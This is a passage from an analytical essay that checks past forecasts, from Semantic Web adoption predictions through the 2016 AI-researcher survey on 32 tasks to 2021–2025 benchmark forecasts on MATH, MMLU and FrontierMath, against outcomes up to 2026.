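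The pessimists mostly repeated the earlier objections. Peng Hwa Ang, a dean at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, thought there was "too much work involved on the part of website owners". An anonymous respondent also pointed to the problem of incentives: "I don't even like to tag my Flickr pictures!" Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher, expected companies such as Apple and Facebook to keep their data to themselves. The law professor Susan Crawford predicted that descriptions of data would improve but remain "opportunistic, siloed, and ad hoc".

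Among the optimists, Bryan Trogdon, president of First Semantic, expected a move "from the age of information to the age of knowledge", with simple tools that revealed hidden connections in data. Robert Cannon, a lawyer at the US Federal Communications Commission, thought early successes would persuade others to try the technology. An anonymous respondent thought the Semantic Web would probably be mainstream by 2015.

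A few people expected other methods to achieve the goals. Hal Eisen, an engineering manager at the search engine Ask.com, wrote that artificial intelligence would "certainly accomplish many if not all of the goals", but thought the Semantic Web was the wrong mechanism. Axel Bruns, an Australian media researcher, expected programs to extract meaning from messy data using brute processing power.

The percentages are weak evidence of how likely respondents thought either outcome was. If all 895 had thought the Semantic Web had a 55% chance of falling short, 100% should have chosen the pessimistic statement. Each statement also combined two claims, so neither fit someone who expected the technology to succeed without users noticing, as the investor Esther Dyson did. "Yes, but we won't call it that," she wrote, adding that "no one will notice".

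### Had it happened by 2020?

The best measurements come from a University of Mannheim project that searches a large public archive of web pages for machine-readable descriptions. The announcement of its 2020 results, *WebDataCommons releases 86.3 billion quads Microdata, Embedded JSON-LD, RDFa, and Microformat data*, reports such markup on 50% of pages and 44% of websites. A year earlier it was on 37% of each. The 2020 archive contained more pages per site, which may explain part of the jump. Brinkmann (2025) gives almost the same shares for October 2024, 51% of pages and 44% of sites, and only 5.7% of pages for 2010. Adoption has been roughly flat since 2020, though Primpeli reports a dip to 41% of sites in 2021.

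These figures are enough to check the dated forecasts, taking Hendler's "next few years" as five.

| Forecast | Made | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost every organisation wants its pages linked to ontologies (Hendler) | 2001 | About 2006 | Markup on 5.7% of pages in 2010 |
| Mainstream adoption (Cardoso) | 2007 | 2012–2017 | Markup on 37% of sites in 2019 |
| 80% of public sites have some markup (Gartner) | 2007 | 2012 | 44% in 2020 and in 2024 |
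| Most pages have some markup (Gartner) | 2007 | 2017 | 37% in 2019, 50% in 2020 |

Gartner's forecast for pages came true only about three years late, on a lead time of ten years. Its forecast for sites was far too optimistic, as adoption stopped growing at little more than half the predicted level.

Most of this growth followed the launch of schema.org in 2011. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, later joined by the Russian company Yandex, agreed on one vocabulary for describing things such as products and recipes. Meusel (2015) gives this initiative much of the credit for the spread of markup. The initiative weakened both the sceptics' main objections, because publishers no longer had to reconcile competing terms and they had a reason to add markup, as Google could show a product's price or a recipe's rating in its search results. The sceptics were right about the obstacles, but they didn't foresee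 that a few powerful companies might remove them. Berners-Lee and his colleagues hadn't planned for this either, as they wanted the Semantic Web to be as decentralised as possible.

The markup is also much simpler than the 2001 article described. In June 2026 schema.org released Google's counts of how many websites use each of its terms. According to PPC Land's *Google and Schema.org finally show how the web uses structured data* (2026), only 12 of schema.org's 958 types of thing appear on more than ten million sites, and most of those describe the page itself, such as its search box or its place in a menu. About half of the types appear on fewer than a thousand sites. Website software generates much of the markup automatically, as Hendler had hoped in 2001 when he wrote that markup should be a by-product of normal computer use. But labels for parts of a page, such as menus, don't include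 the therapist's free times that Lucy's agent would need.

On a strict reading, the optimistic statement was therefore false in 2020, because hardly anyone had the kind of agent proposed, one that could combine facts from sites it had not encountered before and act on them. Berners-Lee had narrowed the goal by then. In an undated interview with BCS, the British professional body for computing, he called the Semantic Web basically "data integration technology" and said its developers had decided to concentrate on the data.

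A generous reader could call the statement true. In 2012 Google introduced its Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things and the relations between them. By May 2020 Google said it had 500 billion facts about five billion things, and anyone who searched for a film or a politician would see some of these facts in a box beside the results. Volunteers had also built Wikidata, a free database with about 90 million entries by the end of 2020. It resembles the 2001 proposal quite closely, because each entry has its own web address and consists of short statements. Many entries also list the identifiers that libraries and museums use for the same person, so a program can move from one catalogue to another.

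But one company owns the Knowledge Graph, and Wikidata's editors work out their terms on a single site. Neither shows that independent publishers can link their data without a central organiser, which was the difficult part of the forecast. The strict reading is therefore fairer, and the 47% were right. Their statement was easier to defend, though, because almost any ambitious plan turns out less effective than its creators hoped.

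### Linking data with language models

Language models have since achieved some of the aims of the Semantic Web without the markup. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that looked at ordinary web pages and clicked and typed as a person would. Such an agent can read a clinic's opening hours in a sentence written for patients, so the office manager doesn't have to add markup. This is close to what Eisen predicted in 2010. A current model will also normally treat "zip code" and "postal code" as equivalent without an ontology that links them.

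Matching records has become easier too. In a study published in 2025, Ralph Peeters, Aaron Steiner and Christian Bizer of the University of Mannheim showed language models pairs of product listings or bibliographic entries and asked whether both described the same thing. They scored the answers with a measure called F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of claimed matches that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of true matches that the program finds):

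$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

GPT-4 scored around 90% or higher on most of the six test sets without any examples, about as well as older programs trained on thousands of labelled pairs. It scored only about 76% on software listings, where two versions of the same program can have nearly identical descriptions.

Even a model with a good score makes many errors on a large database. Suppose two shops list a million products each. That makes a trillion possible pairs, so a quick filter first selects, say, ten candidates for each product. At least nine million of these ten million pairs are not matches. If the model wrongly accepts 1% of those, it creates at least 90,000 false links. These errors can also spread. If a program links A to B and B to C, it may merge all three records even when A and C are obviously different.

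Shared identifiers avoid most of this trouble. Two bookshops that list the same ISBN are almost certainly selling the same edition. Brinkmann reports that, among sites with product markup, the share giving a stock number rose from 21% to 60% in five years. But each shop assigns its own stock numbers, so they seldom help a program match products between shops.

Combining whole databases is harder than matching two product listings because a single misunderstood column can make a whole table wrong. ELT-Bench, a test published by researchers at the University of Illinois in April 2025, required agents to copy data from several systems into one store and build 203 specified tables from it. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 3.9% of the tables right. Anthropic has released several much stronger models since, so this result is a poor guide to what agents can do in October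 2026.

Many organisations still use the older statistical approach for records about people. Splink, a free program from Britain's Ministry of Justice, applies Fellegi and Sunter's theory and can link a million records on a laptop in about a minute. It also shows how much each field contributed to a match, which helps officials justify the decision.

Some pairs will remain doubtful however good the software becomes. The two balloon records don't show whether Elizabeth Cook and Liz Cooke were both born in May. A program would need a third record to find out, perhaps from a doctor or a bank, and the businesses that hold the first two probably have no right to see it.

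## The 32 tasks that AI researchers dated in 2016

Few Semantic Web forecasters gave probabilities, so we can say little more than whether their forecasts were early or late. In 2016, several hundred machine-learning researchers gave both probabilities and dates for 32 narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech, writing a school essay and winning at poker. By mid-2026, the median forecast dates for 28 of the 32 tasks had passed.

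### Who answered and what they forecast

Researchers at AI Impacts, Oxford and Yale ran the survey in May and June 2016. They contacted 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21%) answered (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). The organisers left the survey's subject out of the invitation so that people with strong views about AI would not be more likely to take part. Respondents were similar in most respects to a sample of non-respondents, but their work had been cited less often.

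Each person received four of the 32 tasks at random, so a computer vision specialist might have had to forecast when AI could produce a hit song. Between 24 and 52 people answered about each task, and the organisers split them into two groups whose questions were worded differently. One group estimated how many years it would take for each task to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely to be feasible. Feasible again meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year. The medians for that group therefore come from only about 12 to 26 people per task.

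The table gives that group's median answers for eleven tasks, in years from mid-2016. The last column gives the even-chance figure that Grace and colleagues published, which combines both groups.

| Task | Answers, both groups | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50%, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 37 | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 46 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 7.2 |
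| Handle telephone banking as well as human staff | 31 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 8.2 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 42 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 8 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 42 | 2 | 7 | 15 | 9.6 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 36 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 8.2 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical person | 33 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 7.8 |
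| Compose a song good enough for the US top forty | 38 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 11.4 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 27 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 33 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 45 | 15 | 35 | 55 | 33.8 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 31 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 43.4 |

Fifteen of the 32 median forecasts were exactly ten years. Many respondents probably meant "some time in the next decade or so", so an error of a year or two on those tasks means little.

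### How Levermore scored the dates

In February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, Levermore counted the tasks that somebody had publicly completed. He compared that count with the experts' forecasts for five and a half years after the survey, because a laboratory may need up to a year to complete a task once it is feasible. He judged that ten tasks had been achieved and estimated that the experts had expected about nine.

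To calculate the Brier score, he rounded each probability down to the nearest one the experts had given. The following table reproduces his score, treating the four probabilities below 10% as 10%.

| Rounded probability | Tasks | Achieved | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The gaps add up to 6.80, which gives the experts an average score of 0.21 over the 32 tasks. Levermore also calculated what they would have scored with different dates. The score would have been about 0.27 if every predicted wait had been 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if every wait had been divided by 1.5. When he shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, it was 0.31. He concluded that the experts had been "in general pretty accurate".

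The rounding affects the main score less than one might expect. Drawing a straight line between the stated dates, as in the example in the first section, raises the probability for most of the 24 tasks in the top row. The expected number of achievements is then 9.2, close to Levermore's estimate, and the score is 0.22. The same method gives scores of 0.23 for the later dates and 0.25 for the earlier ones. The experts' own dates still do best, but by much less than in his figures. His rounding exaggerated the differences because a small change in a date can move a task from one step to the next.

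### What a score of 0.21 is worth

The experts got the total about right, unlike Dostert and the AI specialists of 1973. But a total is fairly easy to get right. Even if the tasks had been independent, anything from about five to thirteen tasks solved would have been consistent with the experts' probabilities. The plausible range is wider than that because the tasks were not independent, since one language model can write essays, write code and answer questions.

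A total can also be correct because large errors cancel out. Levermore noticed that software had progressed faster than the experts expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. The experts thought there was a 90% chance that within six years software would beat the best players of Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult, but nobody had shown a program that could. They gave software only a 50% chance of writing Python code within ten years, but Levermore counted that task as done in less than seven.

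Comparing the experts' score with those of shuffled forecasts tests whether the experts knew which tasks would come first. Levermore tried only one shuffle, which scored 0.31, worse than the average of 0.27 over all possible shuffles. About one shuffle in nine scores at least as well as the experts did. The experts probably knew something about the order, but 32 tasks are too few to be confident of it.

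There is an even simpler comparison. Ten of the 32 tasks, or 31%, had been achieved. Somebody who gave every task a 31% chance, without distinguishing poker from the Putnam competition, would have scored

$$0.3125\times(1-0.3125)^2+(1-0.3125)\times0.3125^2\approx0.215$$

This is nearly the same as the experts' score. Their dates for individual tasks therefore added almost nothing to a correct guess about the overall rate. Nobody knew that rate in 2016, but a rough guess would have been good enough, since giving every task a 20% chance would have scored 0.23.

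All of these scores also depend on disputed verdicts. Changing the verdict on a task with a 10% forecast moves the score by 0.025, and there were several candidates:

- Levermore counted the school essay as not achieved, because he could find no essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had earned a high grade. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), counted it as achieved that year.
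- Levermore did not count beating professional testers at all Atari games, although in 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 had exceeded the standard human scores on the 57 games that researchers normally use.
- He counted Python code, but the survey's wording allows the program only a description of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort, a standard sorting method, at work. The models of 2023 had learned from public code that contained quicksort many times over.
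- He counted explaining a program's moves in a game on the strength of ChatGPT's explanations, which sounded plausible but need not have been the real reasons for the moves.

Whether the experts beat a constant guess depends on how four questions are interpreted. If the essay and Atari tasks count as achieved, the experts' score rises to 0.26, worse than the 0.23 from giving every task the same probability, equal to the share of tasks then achieved. If the Python and explanation tasks do not count, the experts' score falls to 0.16, slightly better than the 0.19 from a constant guess recalculated in the same way.

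Levermore's table lists translation, another close call, as not achieved. In the discussion that followed, a reader objected that ChatGPT had passed a few quick tests, and Levermore replied that three bilingual friends still thought they could translate web pages better. The question was about "most types of text" in "most popular languages", and neither argument is strong evidence about that.

### The tasks in October 2026

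Ten years after the survey, the median forecast dates have passed for 28 of the 32 tasks. Three of these need a robot (folding laundry, running a race and assembling Lego). The table gives a judgment on each of the other 25 as of October 2026. "Solved" means that software fairly clearly meets the description, and "disputed" means that the answer depends on how strictly one reads the description. "Not shown" means that no laboratory seems to have demonstrated the task publicly.

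| Task | Median, in years | Levermore, 2023 | October 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Series of Poker | 3 | Yes | Solved | Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Group unfamiliar kinds of object | 4.5 | Yes | Solved | Image models could do this by 2021 |
| Easily searched questions | 5 | Yes | Solved | Chatbots that search the web are fast and usually right |
| Translation | 7 | No | Solved | Judges have sometimes rated the best systems level with professionals |
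| School essay | 7 | No | Solved | Markers give such work good grades |
| Python code | 10 | Yes | Solved | Models write working code for new problems |
| Open-ended factual questions | 10 | Yes | Solved | An ordinary use of chatbots |
| Questions with no definite answer | 10 | Yes | Solved | An ordinary use of chatbots |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 10 | Yes | Solved | Programs rebuild scenes in 3D from a phone video |
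| Learn to sort very long lists | 5 | Yes | Disputed | People wrote the sorting method in the program counted |
| Telephone banking | 6 | No | Disputed | Voice bots handle routine calls, but odd requests are harder |
| Recognise an object seen once | 8 | No | Disputed | Models often can, but few tests compare them with people |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 10 | Yes | Disputed | Good with one speaker, less so with several |
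| Read aloud like a voice actor | 10 | No | Disputed | Fools ordinary listeners, but the task specifies an expert |
| Translate speech learned from subtitled films | 10 | No | Disputed | Whisper learned from captioned recordings, but not only films |
| Top-forty song | 10 | No | Disputed | An AI song topped a smaller US sales chart in 2025 |
| Imitate a new song by a given artist | 10 | No | Disputed | Convincing voices, but people wrote the best-known imitations |
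| All Atari games | 10 | No | Disputed | Done for the standard 57 games, but hundreds more exist |
| New computer game after ten minutes | 10 | No | Disputed | Agents can play some unfamiliar games |
| Explain moves in a game | 10 | Yes | Disputed | The explanation may not be the real reason |
| Find the physical laws of a virtual world | 10 | No | Disputed | Works in simple simulations |
| Angry Birds | 4 | No | Not shown | No published win over the best players |
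| StarCraft II | 5 | No | Not shown | AlphaStar beat 99.8% of ranked players in 2019, not the very best |
| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 5 | No | Not shown | The usual test allows two hours of play |
| Go with as few training games as a person | 8.5 | No | Not shown | The strongest programs train on millions of games |

Nine of the 25 tasks are solved, twelve are disputed and four have not been shown, so the number achieved is between 9 and 21. The experts' dates imply that about 16 should have been feasible by mid-2026. That is near the middle of the range, but the range is so wide that much more optimistic or pessimistic forecasts would also fit.

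The history essay is one of the easier tasks to judge now. In a study published in 2024, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading secretly submitted GPT-4's answers to university psychology exams. Markers did not detect 94% of them and on average gave them better grades than students received. A high-school history essay should be easier than these exams. In 2016 "plagiarism detectors" meant programs that look for copying, not programs that look for AI-written text, which might flag the essay.

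It is hard to tell whether other tasks, such as telephone banking, have been solved. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced a voice bot and announced 45 job cuts, then reversed the cuts. This suggests that the bot could not replace the staff at that bank, but the survey question was about what the best laboratories could build in a year.

The same definition makes the games difficult to judge, because no large laboratory seems to have tried hard to win at Angry Birds, or to have challenged the best StarCraft players again since 2019. Some of the four tasks in the last group may well be feasible, in which case the experts were right and the verdict reflects only what laboratories chose to do. If we go by public demonstrations, though, the experts were overconfident about games. The 90% date has passed for eight of the 25 tasks. At least seven of these should have been achieved,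 but three have not been demonstrated (Angry Birds, StarCraft and the twenty-minute Atari task) and two more are disputed.

Four software tasks had median dates after 2026, and the experts seem to have been too cautious about at least one of them, the Putnam mathematics competition, which is their biggest known error. Nobody appears to have published a bestseller written by software alone. Translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual document is also unsolved. In 2024 Google reported that its Gemini model translated into Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials, but these included a full grammar book. Software proved some previously open mathematical results in 2025 and 2026, but whether it does so routinely and chooses the theorems itself is disputed.

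### The Putnam competition

The Putnam is an annual contest for North American undergraduates, with twelve very hard problems worth ten points each. In 2016, AI researchers' median forecast was that AI would match the best entrants in 35 years, or 2051. They gave it only a 10% chance of doing so by 2031.

In November 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reported a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, for which the best human score was 90. The model writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, checks it for mistakes and revises it, up to sixteen times. The problems had been public for nearly a year by then, so its training data might have included solutions.

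The 2025 contest is better evidence, because the problems were new and computers checked the proofs. Several groups wrote their proofs for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. *LEAP* (2026) reports that its own system and two others each solved all twelve problems. One of those two, Numina-Lean-Agent, relied on Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose language model. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 proved ten of the twelve in Rocq, a different proof checker.

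Student contestants have six hours, while the three Lean systems took between 13.7 and 64.8 hours in total. However, the survey question did not mention a time limit, and a faster computer or several running at once would reduce the time. Software arguably matched the best entrants between late 2025 and mid-2026, about 25 years before the median date.

### How the wording changed the dates

The second group of respondents in 2016 gave the probability that each of the same tasks would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years, while the first group named a year for each given probability. Both kinds of answer are points on the same curve of probability over time, so groups with the same beliefs should give matching answers.

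The two groups' forecasts often did not match. The group that named years gave AI a 50% chance of producing a top-forty song within ten years, while the group that named probabilities gave it 27.5%. Alexander points out that the gap was even larger for the task of grouping unfamiliar objects. One group gave a 50% chance by about the end of 2020, while the other gave 50% by 2026.

For the narrow tasks, people who give probabilities don't always make later forecasts, although AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) describes this effect as consistent. Levermore compared the two versions of the question for ten tasks and found that giving probabilities led to later forecasts for five, equal ones for three and earlier ones for two. The difference can still be large. In 2023, researchers estimated when machines would outperform people at every task, and the median wait was 17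 years with one wording and 34 with the other.

Grace and colleagues knew of no evidence that either wording gives more accurate forecasts, so they combined the two by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. This gave a published forecast of 9.6 years for the essay, while the median that Levermore used is 7 years. If GPT-4 could write a good enough essay in 2023, the 7-year forecast was almost exactly right and the published one was about three years too late, so how accurate the experts appear depends on which figure is used.

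Levermore scored only the version with years because the earliest date in the other version, 2026, had not arrived. It has now, so somebody could score both. The scores would depend heavily on whether a task is judged solved. For example, if software can already compose a top-forty song, the group that said 50% has a squared gap of 0.25 and the group that said 27.5% has one of 0.53. If it cannot, the squared gaps are 0.25 and 0.08.

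### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated nearly all the questions with authors from the same two conferences between June and August 2022. Only about 6% of the respondents had taken part in 2016. The table compares the even-chance dates from the two surveys, as Alexander gives them, with the year in which he judged each task achieved. The date for the Putnam competition comes from the results above.

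| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Group unfamiliar kinds of object | 2020–2021 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Easily searched questions | 2021 | 2026–2027 | 2022 |
| Questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain moves in a game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| School essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
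| Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025–2026 |
| *New York Times* bestseller | 2046 | 2032 | Not yet |

The 2022 respondents predicted that the first three tasks were three to five years away, although Alexander judged that someone had already done them. They also predicted that it would take four to ten years to solve five tasks that, in his view, ChatGPT could do at its release, about three months after the survey closed.

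Some of this may be a matter of interpretation. Pluribus won at poker, but its designers gave every player a fresh stack of chips for each hand, whereas the World Series is a tournament that eliminates players who run out of chips. The Python question is ambiguous too. People may also assume that nobody would ask them to date something that already exists. The speech researchers who in 2015 gave a future date for dictation on most new PCs probably read more into the statement than it said. But none of this can explain the forecasts for the ChatGPT tasks, which were still unsolved when people answered.

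Alexander makes the 2022 survey look worse than it was when he writes that nine tasks came early and none came late or on time. He was writing in June 2023, and the earliest median date in the survey was 2024, so no task could have been late yet. Six of the median dates have since arrived. Software did four of those tasks (object grouping, Python, the essay and easily searched questions) earlier than expected, but it has not been shown to do the other two, Angry Birds (median 2024) and StarCraft (median 2025). His count also depends on a few verdicts. He lists transcription and the filmed scene as achieved when he discusses the 2016 survey, but not when he discusses the 2022 one.

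In his other, more informative test, he compared the order in which the 2022 respondents expected tasks to be achieved with the actual order. He found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The figure is rough because many tasks had not been achieved when he calculated it, but it agrees with the weak evidence about order from 2016.

In the six years between the surveys, the experts' dates moved later by a median of three years. The dates would have stayed the same if the experts had learned nothing and kept to them, and moved by six years if they had always named the same number of years. Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a wait that sounds right for an easy, medium or hard problem, whatever the year. If so, the 2016 group might have succeeded partly because it happened to be asked at the right time.

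That cannot be the whole explanation, because the forecasts for three hard tasks moved much earlier. The date for the Putnam moved 24 years earlier, to 2027, which turned out to be only a year or two too late. The date for writing a bestseller moved 14 years earlier, and the date for proving publishable theorems moved 29 years earlier, from 2066 to 2037. The bestseller forecast may have started to change by 2019, when respondents to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, gave a 50% chance of reaching that milestone by 2034. Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions, so their dates are not strictly comparable.

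*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the third survey, a much larger one from October 2023. Grace and her colleagues recruited from six conferences and journals instead of two, with a response rate of 15%. They asked about 39 tasks, including all 32 from 2016 whether or not anyone had since done them, and collected around 250 estimates for each. The larger sample makes these medians much less noisy than those of 2016, but it can't correct a mistake that most researchers share.

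Although ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both been released since the previous survey, the combined forecasts moved earlier for only 21 of the 32 original tasks and later for the other 11. The date by which a task had an even chance of being solved moved one year earlier on average. Because the surveys were more than a year apart, the average wait until that date fell by a little over two years. The wait was still 22 years for proving publishable theorems and 27 years for solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

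## Forecasts of mathematics and coding benchmarks from 2021 to 2026

Of the 25 software tasks from the 2016 survey that have come due, twelve are still in dispute, mostly because their descriptions are ambiguous. Benchmarks avoid much of this trouble because they are fixed sets of test problems, so optimists and pessimists can usually agree on the best score achieved by a given date, such as 30 June 2022. Forecasters can also assign probabilities across the whole range of scores, which shows both what they expect and how confident they are.

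A benchmark score depends on the rules of the test and on who does the testing. Forecasts for MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions, assumed that the software had no calculator, because some of the problems become easy for a program that can try a thousand possible answers. Under those rules, the best score at the end of June 2023 was 69.6%. That August, researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, OpenAI reported a score of about 25% for its o3 model, while Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, measured about 19%.

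Benchmarks also leave out much of the work they are meant to represent. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning problems, each with a clear goal and quick feedback. As Epoch AI points out, real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once, so a program that does well on RE-Bench can't necessarily do a researcher's job.

### The 2021 forecasts of MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of progress on several benchmarks. He offered $5,000 in prizes for each question on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score on each benchmark as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The two best-known benchmarks were MATH, which Steinhardt's group had created and on which the best system then scored 6.9%, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice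 questions ranging from high-school to postgraduate level.

The forecasters predicted that the best score on MATH in June 2022 would be 12.7%, and many of them thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The best score was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the best score was about 68%. Both results were far into the upper tail of the forecasts.

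The forecasters expected MATH scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in June 2025, a trend that would reach 80% by about 2028. Steinhardt thought the forecasts were too bold and wrote that this "still just seems wild to me". The Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) asked for the best score by 1 January 2025. It was 94.8%, 43 points above the forecast for June 2025.

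However, the error for 2022 depended on a single day. The score of 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model trained on extra mathematical text, which Google published on the day the question resolved. The previous best was about 7%. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been almost 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. The forecasters would have looked cautious again within a year, but any one annual result is a poor measure of their skill when the best score can jump this far in a day.

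Hypermind's software also limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities, but this probably explains little of the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought it about 90% likely that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the 2026 MATH score, using software with no such limit. The score reached in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

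However, the forecasters were somewhat too optimistic about a third benchmark, which measured how well image-recognition software resists deliberate attempts to fool it.

Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than the forecasters, though his evidence was anecdotal. He had expected less progress than the forecasters had, he considered himself more optimistic than most colleagues, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what software could do.

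### Forecasts made after the surprise

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had expected slightly more progress than there was. The best MMLU score, 86.4%, fell at the 66th percentile, so he had expected less. *The AI Risk Spectrum* presents both forecasts as further underestimates, which is incorrect for MATH.

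In July 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt thought that simply combining two existing methods would give about 74%. Hypermind's forecast was nearly 14 points too low. On MATH, forecasters on the Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* were slightly too optimistic, with a median of 76.3% and a lower quartile of 70.7%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, ranks Metaculus and Steinhardt as the best calibrated in this experiment and Hypermind as the worst. The ranking is based on only two benchmarks, so it could easily have been different.

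The 69.6% came from OpenAI's paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which also described a system that scored about 10 points higher. The rules excluded that system because of its training data. If it had counted, the Metaculus median would have been a few points too low instead of nearly 7 points too high.

Steinhardt had published his reasoning, so he could check that too. He had named most of the causes of progress on MATH, including larger models and better step-by-step working. But he had forgotten an important one, that companies usually train larger models on more text, which improves them further. He had also overlooked that the next record-holder might get less extra training on mathematics than Minerva, and it did. Most of the improvements he listed occurred, although he had expected only some of them to.

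### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, allows a comparison of specialists with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and the rest experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. They worked through four stages, revising their forecasts in teams and writing down their reasons (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The organisers offered prizes for good explanations and rewards for accuracy.

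Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025, including four on AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
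| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These seem to be the probabilities of a result at least as good as the real one. If so, a well-calibrated group's figures would vary but average about 50% over many questions. The superforecasters averaged 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. Four questions are a small sample, and they are related because the same advances in language models improved all four results, but both groups put every one of those results below 50%.

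The superforecasters were especially cautious about MATH at first. In the first stage, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just scored. Some may not have heard of Minerva's result, or may have run out of time to revise their answers. They raised their forecasts later, after at least one participant warned the others about Steinhardt's results.

The experts did better on all four AI questions, but very few experts may have answered them. Hadshar reports that only five to nine AI specialists answered the tournament's questions about advanced AI. If similar numbers answered the benchmark questions, one or two unusually optimistic people could account for much of the difference.

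Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so their caution about AI did not come from a general distrust of new inventions. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

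Individual participants in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. For MATH, though, predicting no change would have been very inaccurate. The median of the participants' answers was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecast.

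### Forecasts for 2025

A later group did much better when forecasting about a year ahead. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to predict several benchmark scores for the end of that year. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of the 421 participants. Most had come through social media or the site's newsletter, and most had only a few years of experience in AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the sample was unusually optimistic about AI progress.

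Three of the starting scores have two values because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The last column shows how many of the participants' 80% ranges contained the outcome. If the participants were well calibrated, about 80% of the ranges should have contained it.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
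| SWE-bench Verified, fixing problems in Python projects | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, which is almost perfect calibration. But the hundreds of ranges all covered the same five events, so they are much weaker evidence of calibration than hundreds of ranges for separate events would be. Epoch AI also corrected the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review, and the 86% may refer to the earlier figure.

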